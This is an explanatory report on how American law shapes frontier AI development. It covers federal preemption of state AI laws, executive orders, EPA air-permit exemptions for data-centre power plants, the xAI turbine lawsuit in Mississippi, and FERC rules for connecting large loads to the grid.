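# Data-centre exemptions, federal preemption of state AI laws, and frontier AI development in the United States

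## How American law reaches a frontier developer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Several laws define it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. American law affects both their inputs (the land, electricity, chips and buildings that training requires) and their conduct (how they train and test models, what they report about them, and on what terms they release them).

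Different governments have the main powers at each point. A county board can stop a data centre but has almost no say over what a company trains inside one. California can make a large developer publish its safety plans regardless of where its data centres are. Since 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump has eased federal rules on inputs and fought state rules on conduct. It is harder to tell whether any of this has changed how quickly or carefully companies train models.

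### What a training site needs

The industry measures a data centre by the electricity it can draw. If each AI chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts day and night, about as much as 115,000 American homes. By 2025 developers were planning much larger sites. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, announced a design of 1,200 megawatts. Electricity regulators call a single customer of this kind a large load, and the federal proposal of October 2025 set the threshold at only 20 megawatts.

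Delay is expensive at this scale. If the chips in the example cost $30,000 each, the developer has spent $3 billion on them. If they stay useful for five years, each month they sit without power wastes about $50 million. The developer probably worries more about losing time to its rivals. If it is short of computing power, opening the site six months late may delay its next model by six months too, although the delay will matter less if it can rent capacity elsewhere.

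Much of the wait is for a grid connection. PJM runs the grid for 13 states and the District of Columbia. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explained that, under PJM's existing rules, a large data centre that wanted full service would probably have to wait until every necessary network upgrade was complete. So a rule that takes six months off a permit or a grid connection can be worth more to a developer than one that trims its costs.

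### Who holds which power

Congress can regulate commerce among the states, a power broad enough to cover both data centres and AI models. It has long used that power to regulate inputs to AI development, through statutes on air pollution and electricity, but has done much less to regulate developers' conduct. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, Congress has enacted no comprehensive framework for AI.

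Federal agencies work within the authority Congress gave them. The Environmental Protection Agency writes air-pollution rules, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, and the Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology. The president supervises the agencies and steers them through executive orders.

States hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. A state legislature therefore needs no special grant of power to regulate AI developers, and states often move first when a technology is new. States also regulate inputs such as electricity, and their utility commissions set the prices and terms on which local utilities sell power to data centres. According to Foley & Lardner, FERC affirmed in December 2025 that states keep exclusive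 authority over retail electricity sales, the location of power plants and the mix of plants.

Counties and towns decide through zoning whether a data centre can be built on a given piece of land, and some have paused approvals of new ones. Their state delegated this power to them and can generally take it back. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, notes that federal statutes often spare "State" laws without mentioning local ones. This wording could matter for AI bills, because the Supreme Court has twice read such a clause to protect local rules as well, once for pesticide ordinances and once for tow-truck regulation.

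### How federal law displaces state law

When federal and state rules for the same company conflict, valid federal law displaces the state rule under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts decide how far it extends by asking what Congress intended.

Express preemption rests on the words of a federal statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court relied on that provision to stop a state from regulating how airlines advertised their fares.

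Implied preemption is preemption that a court infers, and one ground for it is a conflict between federal and state law. The Supreme Court has given the example of a federal law forbidding the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law forbidding the sale of those with less than 8%. No seller could obey both, so the state law would be preempted. Courts also find a conflict where a company could obey both laws but the state's would obstruct Congress's purpose.

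The other ground is that federal law occupies the whole field, because federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state may not set its own radiation-safety standards for reactors. This is the most drastic kind of preemption, since it removes even state laws that agree with federal ones, and the Supreme Court is wary of it. In 1983 the Court let California hold up new nuclear plants until a state agency found that there was adequate storage for spent fuel, because it accepted that the state's concern was economic rather than safety.

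Congress can also choose whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that leaves stricter state rules standing, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, states cannot add requirements for slaughterhouses, even where a slaughterhouse could comply with both the state and federal rules. Much of the argument over a national AI standard is about which of the two it should be. Where Congress has been unclear, courts have to decide whether a federal standard is a ceiling, and their decisions can be hard to predict. In 2000 the Supreme Court threw out a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted a driver's airbag, because it found that federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. In 2011 it let a similar claim against Mazda over a rear seatbelt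 go ahead, because it judged that giving carmakers a choice of rear seatbelts had mattered less to the regulators.

How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. The Supreme Court reads "related to", the phrase in the airline statute, very broadly. It reads "covering", the word in the railroad safety statute, more narrowly, so a federal rule displaces a state law only if it largely encompasses the state law's subject. A House draft of June 2026 would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That is not one of the familiar formulas, so judges would have to decide how directly a state law must aim at development to be barred.

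Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not issue orders to state governments, so a preemption clause must give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. The Airline Deregulation Act is valid because, in substance, it gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control. A moratorium on state AI laws, meaning a federal ban on making or enforcing them for a set number of years, would likewise have to amount to a right for developers.

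Judges disagree on how readily to find preemption. The Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' police powers unless it makes that purpose clear. But Adkins and colleagues found that the Court applies this presumption inconsistently, and that since 2016 several federal appeals courts have dropped it where a statute has an express preemption clause.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

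States also may not unduly restrict interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court inferred this limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, from Congress's power over that commerce. In 1970, in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, the Court used it to strike down an Arizona rule that would have made growers pack their Arizona cantaloupes inside the state.

Courts usually strike down a state law that openly discriminates against out-of-state business. Under the *Pike* test, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike survives unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. State AI laws generally treat both alike, so the debate over them is mostly about whether they pass the *Pike* test.

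That test looks weaker than it did. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was, and most of the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. Pork producers sued, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against them by five to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that all nine Justices rejected the producers' main theory, a near-automatic rule against state laws that control conduct elsewhere. Five Justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought judges could weigh such burdens against local benefits. The producers still lost because two Justices in the majority saw no substantial burden and the other three thought judges could not do this weighing.

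In the pork case, the Justices left open how to treat two states that make conflicting demands on the same company. This matters for AI because critics of state AI laws object mainly to a "patchwork" of differing state rules that one company must meet at the same time. The decision makes their argument harder to win but does not quite rule it out.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) noted in *Executive Orders* that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, and that their legal effect depends on the circumstances. The Supreme Court set the basic limit in 1952, after President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote, in an opinion quoted by the National Constitution Center, that the power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.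 Neither gives a president a general power to cancel state laws. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them the authority to do so.

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, did not overturn state AI laws or claim to, as Bullock (2025) pointed out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. Some headlines had suggested otherwise. An executive order can tell federal officials how to use their existing powers, and this one directed Justice Department lawyers to challenge state laws and agencies to look for grants they could withhold. Meanwhile the state laws stay in force. In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt warned companies that state attorneys general could keep enforcing them and that any Supreme Court ruling was years away.

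The order also told presidential advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill is to leave alone state laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), so it mainly targets state laws on conduct.

### From 2025 to December 2026

- 1 July 2025: the Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws from the president's budget bill.
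- 23 July 2025: Trump signs an order to speed up federal permits for data centres.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a safety and transparency law for frontier developers.
- 23 October 2025: the energy secretary directs FERC to start writing rules on connecting large loads to the grid.
- Late 2025: an attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill fails for want of support in the Senate, as Tech Policy Press recounted.
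- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 18 December 2025: FERC orders PJM to rewrite its rules for data centres beside power plants.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 9 January 2026: the attorney general sets up the AI Litigation Task Force that the December order called for, a date that comes from the law firm Baker Botts.
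- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the House draft, with a three-year bar on state laws, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release, and the Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July.
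- September 2026: Senate negotiators draft a bill to let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, a result that Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, called a possible turning point for the industry.

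The June 2026 entry seems inconsistent with the others. Through 2025 the federal government loosened its own rules on inputs and opposed state rules on conduct, and the December order's stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Six months later the same administration was deciding when one company could offer its best models. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the outcome as licensing in practice, although no law requires a licence.

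Officials may have come to take the risks more seriously as the models improved, or the White House may have objected all along more to states regulating AI than to regulation itself. The Senate draft also combines federal power over releases with an end to state rules, but it is weak evidence of what the White House wants because it comes from senators. Londono (2026) wrote after the midterms, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, that the administration still wanted a light touch and that any stricter bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

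## Exemptions from environmental review and air-pollution permits

The federal government has eased environmental rules for data centres through an executive order of July 2025 and steps the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took in 2026. These measures vary widely in legal force. The order mostly directs agencies to act. Some of EPA's steps are already in effect, while others are proposals that it could still change or drop.

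### The permitting order of July 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), on 23 July 2025. Its benefits go to "qualifying projects". A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

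The order's definition of a data-centre project requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, so a smaller data centre cannot qualify by any route and a larger one has in effect qualified. The other routes matter for the things a data centre depends on, such as substations, gas pipelines, turbines and chip factories, which can qualify in their own right. The 100,000-chip site in the previous section, at 140 megawatts, would meet the requirement, and any new site that a company builds to train frontier models probably would too.

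One part of the order deals with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, such as leasing land, funding a project or granting a wetlands permit. NEPA sets no pollution limits, and it does not apply to a company that builds on private land with its own money and needs no federal permit. Congress has also exempted EPA's decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA, so this part of the order does not affect air permits.

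The order narrows NEPA review partly through categorical exclusions. An agency creates one when it finds that a class of actions normally does no significant harm and so needs no detailed study. Agencies had ten days to tell the White House's Council on Environmental Quality which existing exclusions could help qualifying projects, and the council is to work with them on new ones. An agency can use its own existing exclusions, or adopt another agency's, without writing a rule. To create a new one, it must follow its own procedures, and opponents can challenge the result in court.

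Since 2023 the statute has exempted loans and grants from review when the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses them. Trump's executive order added a presumption that an agency lacks such control if it pays for less than half of the project. A $400 million federal loan towards a $1 billion campus would therefore not trigger a review by itself. Agencies can apply the presumption at once, but it does not bind judges, who might find that an agency with a 40% share did control the project.

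EPA proposed to go further in June 2026, according to *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026). The proposal would set page limits, narrow the scope of reviews, and impose firmer deadlines that would cut the average time for a full environmental impact statement from about four years to two.

The order also opens FAST-41, a federal fast track named after part of a 2015 transport law. A federal council uses it to coordinate permits for large infrastructure projects. The council's executive director can, without a new rule, list a qualifying project on a public dashboard with a schedule for each review, which puts some pressure on agencies to meet their dates. Full status as a "covered project" helps a project more, partly because it cuts the time opponents have to sue over a federal permit from six years to two. But Congress set the conditions for that status, so the president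 can only tell the council to look for every route the statute allows.

The Interior and Energy departments are to offer federal sites to developers, and the Defense Department is to competitively lease suitable land on military bases. All three can do this under existing powers. But a lease is a federal decision, so choosing a federal site may trigger NEPA review unless an exclusion applies.

Most of the rest needs further agency action. The Commerce Department is to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives, within what Congress has funded. The Army had 180 days to consider whether data-centre work in wetlands and waterways needs its own standing permit. Wildlife agencies are to assess ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project, and EPA is to rewrite air, water and waste rules that slow qualifying projects.

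The order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot use it to sue over a slow permit. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond wrote in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that the order's benefits depend on agencies carrying out its instructions. Almost the only change Trump made by signature alone was revoking President Joe Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure.

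### What EPA did in 2026

EPA's authority over data centres mainly covers the engines that supply their electricity. Large sites keep diesel generators for backup, and a growing number burn gas on site because a grid connection would take too long. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, a company needs a permit before it builds a large source of air pollution. States issue most of these permits under plans that have the force of federal law once EPA approves them.

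The requirements of an air permit depend on the tonnage of pollution. ICAC (2025), a trade group for makers of pollution controls, puts the threshold for a major source at 250 tons of a pollutant a year where the air meets federal standards, or 100 tons in certain listed industries. The threshold is lower where the air fails the standards, and it falls further as the air gets worse. A major source must go through a public process and install strict controls, while a minor source gets a lighter and quicker permit.

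| EPA step | Status in autumn 2026 | Effect on how much a plant may emit |
|---|---|---|
| January: limits for new gas turbines | Final rule | Sets the limits; its carve-out for portable turbines has not taken effect |
| May: building before a permit | Proposed | None |
| May: running emergency engines | Clarification, in use | Confirms up to 50 hours a year of non-emergency running |
| June: shorter NEPA reviews | Proposed | None |
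| July: public notice for minor sources | Proposed | None |
| July: Acid Rain Program and islanded power | Guidance, in use | Removes one programme's requirements from off-grid plants |
| Temporary turbines as mobile equipment | Under discussion | Could take whole power plants out of site permits |

The January rule dealt with EPA's national emission limits for new stationary gas turbines. It also addressed whether a turbine on a trailer counts as stationary, which was the important question for data centres. EPA wrote that treating portable turbines as mobile equipment could reduce the permitting burden, as Harder (2026) reported in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*. The agency added an exclusion for these turbines, but it will apply only if EPA later adopts separate standards for them as "nonroad" equipment, a category that includes construction machinery. EPA also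 acknowledged concerns about air quality around sites that run many temporary turbines together. The environmental law group Earthjustice, in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, took the rule to mean that such turbines need permits before they can run.

EPA may now be writing the nonroad standards. John Walke, who directs the federal clean air programme at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Harder in September that senior EPA officials had described a hasty proposal driven by concern for data centres. When Harder asked EPA, a spokesperson pointed to the January rule. The Clean Air Act excludes emissions from nonroad engines from a site's total, so a group of trailer-mounted turbines that could emit well over 1,000 tons a year might count as zero towards the major-source threshold. EPA could partly offset this by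 setting strict standards for the turbines, but those would apply to each machine separately and would not stop a company from parking dozens in one place.

A developer currently may not "begin actual construction" of a major source before it has its New Source Review permit. The May proposal would redefine that phrase so that the developer could lay cement pads, wiring and piping, and build other parts that emit nothing, while it waits. It would still need the permit before it ran the turbines, and it would bear the risk that the state refuses the permit or demands a different design. Jones noted the opposing concern that a project may seem well advanced to its neighbours before regulators make the most important decisions.

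In the same month, EPA clarified that certain emergency engines may run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies to help stabilise the grid for data centres. The limit is small for each engine, but a large campus can have more than 80 of them.

The proposal on minor sources has drawn the most opposition. States must currently give public notice and allow 30 days for comment before they approve certain minor-source permits. EPA would let each state decide whether to do so. It published the proposal on 7 July 2026 and had received more than 4,200 comments when the comment period closed on 21 August, according to *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026). The change would also apply to some chemical plants and to facilities that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide.

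EPA's July guidance is narrower. The Acid Rain Program requires power plants to hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit and to monitor their emissions continuously. In its announcement, EPA (2026) reasoned that the programme does not cover islanded plants, which serve a site directly and have no connection to the public grid, because they neither sell electricity nor have to report to the Energy Department as generators. The programme may apply if the owner later connects the plant to the grid. Other air permits apply in either case.

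The extra sulphur pollution from a gas plant is probably small, because the fuel contains little sulphur. The programme's nitrogen oxide limits were written for coal boilers, so exempting gas turbines does not loosen any limit on their nitrogen oxides. Reduced monitoring may matter more, especially at a plant whose permit depends on a promise to keep emissions below a certain tonnage.

### A gas plant 60 pounds under the line

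A power plant in San Antonio, Texas, shows how much can depend on such a promise. Vantage Data Centers has been building two campuses in the city since December 2023. When it could not connect to the local utility, it partnered with VoltaGrid, which builds gas-fired generation, to put 423 megawatts on the two sites. In July 2026 Sierra Club and Public Citizen (2026) gave both companies 60 days to fix alleged violations of the Clean Air Act or face a lawsuit. Most of the details here come from the groups' notice, so they are one side's account. Neither company responded to Harder's request for comment.

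A regulator would classify the plant in four steps.

1. Find the local threshold. San Antonio's air fails the federal ozone standard, and in July 2024 EPA rated the failure "serious". In a serious area a source is major if it could emit 50 tons or more a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. With clean air the line would have been 250 tons.
2. Work out what the plant could emit. The regulator counts the maximum the equipment could emit, not what the owner expects, unless an enforceable limit holds it lower.
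3. Apply the limit in the permit. VoltaGrid's caps nitrogen oxides at 49.97 tons a year, as Harder reported. That is 0.03 tons, or 60 pounds, below the line, so the plant is a minor source if the cap is enforceable.
4. Decide what else belongs to the same source. Pollution from separate equipment counts together if it is on adjacent land, belongs to the same industrial group and is under common control. Vantage has its own minor-source permits for diesel backup generators, 86 on one campus and 65 on the other. If a campus's generators and its gas plant are one source, the generators need to add only 60 pounds of nitrogen oxides a year to make the whole campus major.

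A major source in San Antonio would have to match the lowest emission rate that any plant of its type has achieved, even if that is expensive. It would also have to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere in the region and show that the project's benefits significantly outweigh its social and environmental harms, and the public would have a chance to comment. The campuses' four minor-source permits imposed none of these requirements.

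The fourth step depends mainly on common control. The two groups argue that the power plants exist only to serve the campuses and that the companies describe their arrangement as a partnership. The companies obtained their permits on the basis that each plant and each data centre is a separate source.

If VoltaGrid's two power plants each stay under the 50-ton cap, together they will emit less than 100 tons, or about 0.24 tons per megawatt of capacity. By their opponents' figures, the turbines that power xAI's data centre in Memphis could emit about 3.4 tons per megawatt, about 14 times as much. VoltaGrid might meet the cap with good pollution controls or by running the engines for fewer hours, but the groups say that the permits require neither, and do not require enough monitoring to show whether the plants comply. In June 2026 VoltaGrid applied for operating limits at one plant, but the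 groups consider those limits too weak.

A company can legitimately stay below a threshold, and one that accepts a strict cap to avoid a slower permit may well pollute less than it otherwise would. But it has to actually stay under the cap, and a margin of 60 pounds leaves almost no room for error. VoltaGrid's own applications also list emissions of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, at about 32 tons a year for one plant and 20 for the other. Both figures exceed the Clean Air Act's threshold of 10 tons a year for a major source of a single hazardous pollutant.

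A similar argument has begun in Georgia, where VoltaGrid applied to build a 90-megawatt plant beside a data centre owned by Serverfarm, and the two companies filed separate applications. In its *VoltaGrid and Serverfarm Enforcement Request* (2026), the Southern Environmental Law Center also alleged that at least 36 of the 37 planned diesel generators were already in place without the permit they needed. The Georgia plant would also be hard to classify under EPA's Acid Rain guidance. It will be islanded if it stays off the public grid, but VoltaGrid plans to sell its power to Serverfarm, and selling electricity is one of EPA's two tests for applying the programme.

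### xAI's turbines in Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, got its power running without an air permit at all. Its Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the gas turbines that supply it are just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, a count that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) took from the local outlet Mississippi Today.

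The regulator issued a permit for a plant of 41 turbines on 10 March 2026, over objections from the NAACP (2026), the civil rights organisation. In April the NAACP sued over the turbines xAI had already been running without a permit. By its account, there were then at least 27 turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, and they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the highest major-source threshold. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The alleged emissions later rose to more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

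Much of the case depends on whether turbines mounted on trailers count as stationary. Federal rules, as quoted by DeSoto County News, define a stationary turbine as "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing ...". A turbine on a trailer can be moved, but it stays still while it generates power. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP with Earthjustice, told the outlet that the exception normally covers much smaller machines, such as a generator towed behind a car.

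In June 2026 the Justice Department took xAI's side, asking to join the case and have the judge dismiss it. The Mississippi Free Press quoted the department's argument that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote in support and cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. EPA joined the motion in July, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (2026).

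The legal question reaches beyond xAI because the government claimed the power to end a lawsuit that private citizens brought against a polluter under the Clean Air Act. In 2023 the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's fraud suit over the whistleblower's objection. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), the Justice Department argued that the Clean Air Act and the president's constitutional control of enforcement gave it a similar power here. The plaintiffs replied that the fraud statute has materially different wording and that no court had ever read the Clean Air Act that way.

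Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved plan and that the regulator's letter did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits take over the president's job of enforcing the law, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

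Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026), but the company has lost its main explanation for having no permit, at least in this court. The regulator's letter may still help xAI if Brown sets penalties, since she accepted that the state had told the company its view.

The government has also appealed to the Fifth Circuit over Brown's handling of its request to join the case, and asked that court to pause the proceedings. xAI supported the request on 12 October, saying the American military relies on its model, Grok, for targeting. Brown set a hearing for 24 August on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. In late November, Earthjustice's page on the case listed no order to switch off the turbines.

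### Procedure, pollution and enforcement

EPA says it is speeding up permits without weakening environmental protection. The Data Center Coalition, which represents most developers of AI infrastructure, agrees. Michele Nellenbach, its vice president of federal affairs, told Harder that faster building and robust safeguards "are not mutually exclusive". Supporters say duplicated procedures delay projects the country needs. EPA also argues that off-grid power keeps data-centre costs out of household bills.

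EPA is right that most of the published proposals, including those on early construction, public notice and NEPA, would leave emission limits unchanged. Critics reply that people rely on these procedures to find out whether a plant is within its limits. In Georgia, for example, VoltaGrid registered to do business in the state three days after public comments pointed out that it had not. The slip was small, but someone outside the company and the agency had read the application closely enough to catch it. A careful reader might also notice when two applications describe the same plant.

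Critics want public notice for catching errors, but Chemnick (2026), in *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits*, reported that environmentalists also hope public backlash will slow or stop contentious projects. EPA wants to remove that delay. It says states may keep public notice if they want it, but advocates expect states with weak protections to drop it and rush permits out.

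According to Sierra Club and Public Citizen, Texas issued the San Antonio permits without any public notice, although the federal requirement was in force. So the requirement protects people less than its defenders suggest. Repealing it would probably have the most effect in states that give notice only because federal law requires it.

Pollution limits also have to be enforced. In Southaven, the state regulator said no permit was needed, and EPA and the Justice Department backed the effort to end the case, so enforcement was left to a private organisation. Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Harder that Trump was attempting "a wholesale bypass of environmental law". That is too strong for the published proposals, most of which leave pollution limits unchanged. It better describes the government's position in the xAI case, which, if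 it had prevailed, would have let the government shut down private enforcement against any polluter it favoured.

The pollution at stake is large, by critics' estimate. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026) counted 74 planned gas plants that would connect directly to data centres, and calculated that they could release 44,281 tons of nitrogen oxides and 32,684 tons of fine particles. If all 74 stayed just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, they would emit only about 18,500 tons, so more than half of the estimated total must come from plants that count as major sources anywhere in the country. Actual emissions will depend on whether regulators classify the plants as major sources, so a rule that classified temporary turbines as mobile equipment could matter more than anything EPA has yet published.

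## Federal rules for connecting data centres to the grid

Many developers burn gas on site because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. The Energy Department and FERC have been trying to shorten that wait since 2025. By early December 2026 FERC had approved some new kinds of grid service, but most of the new connection rules were still proposals.

### How a large load gets power

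A data centre usually buys electricity from a local utility, as a household does. The utility needs transmission service, the right to move power across the high-voltage grid. In much of the country, it gets this from a regional grid operator such as PJM. FERC regulates six of these operators. Their regions account for nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*).

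The developer asks the utility for a connection of a certain size. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations could carry the extra load, including on the hottest days and after a major line fails. If not, the engineers specify network upgrades, such as a new line or a larger transformer. In some regions the study alone takes about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Building the upgrades often takes several years because the utility has to obtain land, permits and scarce equipment.

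Developers lengthen the queue by applying in several places for the same data centre and building wherever they get power first. Each utility then has to plan for a project that may go elsewhere. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in a band of states from Oklahoma to North Dakota, charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its basic study of a large load. FERC thought the deposits would discourage speculative requests. They may deter a developer without funding, but a big company could easily pay them in several places at once, since the chips in a 140-megawatt site cost $3 billion.

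Utilities have usually spread the cost of network upgrades across all their transmission customers and recovered it over decades. That worked reasonably well when demand grew slowly and came from many small customers, but it is harder to defend when a few customers cause most of the growth. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in the area served by Dominion, mainly in Virginia, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Data centres caused most of that growth. That is about $1.2 million per megawatt, or $170 million for a 140-megawatt site. If a developer cancels after the utility has built the upgrades, the other customers keep paying for them.

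The region also needs enough power plants. PJM forecast in 2025 that its peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those gigawatts. It has since lowered its 2030 forecast by a little under 1 gigawatt.

### Data centres beside power plants

A developer can avoid some of the wait by building next to a power plant and connecting on the plant's side of its existing grid connection. The industry calls this co-location. The data centre may then need little power from anywhere else.

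It was unclear who regulated data centres co-located with power plants. FERC oversees a generator's connection to the interstate grid, while states oversee sales to the final customer, and co-location involves both. It was also unclear what the data centre should pay towards the grid. A developer could argue that it should pay nothing because it took no power from the grid. But the data centre may draw on the grid immediately if the plant fails, and even on a normal day it relies on the grid to keep voltage and frequency steady. PJM's tariff, its FERC-approved rulebook, did not settle these questions, and the think tank FAI found that transmission owners in PJM each treated co-location differently.

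FERC first dealt with the problem case by case. In November 2024 it rejected a plan to supply more power to a data centre beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It found only that the parties had not shown why they needed to depart from PJM's standard contract, so the decision gave other developers little guidance. FERC confirmed the decision in April 2025 but left others free to propose special contracts, according to Troutman Energy Report. By then FERC had opened a broader case on PJM's rules.

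FERC decided that case on 18 December 2025. Several parties argued that co-location belonged to the states when the data centre bought its power directly from the plant. FERC disagreed and held that it has exclusive authority over how generators connect to the interstate grid, as JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* recounted. It found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable, the legal test for changing one, and ordered PJM to offer co-located customers four kinds of service:

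- Full network service, the traditional kind. PJM plans for the data centre's entire demand, as if the plant beside it did not exist.
- Interim service, which is new. The data centre connects before the network upgrades are ready and accepts interruptions until they are.
- Firm contract demand, also new. The customer reserves a fixed amount of grid power and promises not to exceed it. A 500-megawatt data centre beside a 400-megawatt plant might reserve 100 megawatts.
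- Non-firm contract demand, the third new service. The customer sets a limit in the same way, but PJM can interrupt the supply.

Interim service could be worth a great deal to a frontier developer. In the earlier example of a site with $3 billion of chips, an idle year costs about $600 million and an idle hour about $70,000. If the grid operator cut the site off for 100 hours a year, the developer would lose about $7 million of chip time, compared with about $50 million if it waited one month for the upgrades. A training run can save its progress and resume, although a sudden cut may waste some work. The developer could also run backup generators during the interruptions if its air permits allow enough hours.

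FERC also decided that PJM's old rules let large customers use on-site generation too freely to reduce their share of grid charges. PJM then had to write the details. According to a June 2026 post by Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted part of PJM's first attempt in April 2026, and in June it upheld most of the December decision, set terms for the three new services, and told PJM to revise other parts.

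### From a national rule to six orders

Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted FERC to go much further. He cannot tell FERC, an independent commission, how to decide a case, but a 1977 law lets him propose a rule that it must consider. On 23 October 2025 he proposed national rules for connecting large loads, with fourteen principles to guide them. He asked FERC to standardise study deposits, to study data centres together with new power plants, and to make each large customer pay the full cost of the network upgrades it needed.

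FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 groups. In April 2026 it agreed that reform was urgent and promised to act. On 18 June it issued six orders, one to each regional operator under its authority, instead of the draft national rule that many observers had expected.

| | Energy Department proposal, October 2025 | FERC orders, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One national rule | Six orders, each to one regional operator |
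| Threshold for a large load | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts, connected above 69 kilovolts |
| Network upgrades | The large load pays 100% | A minimum contribution, backed by credit |
| Federal authority | Over every large load's connection to FERC-regulated transmission | Over transmission service and the studies it requires |

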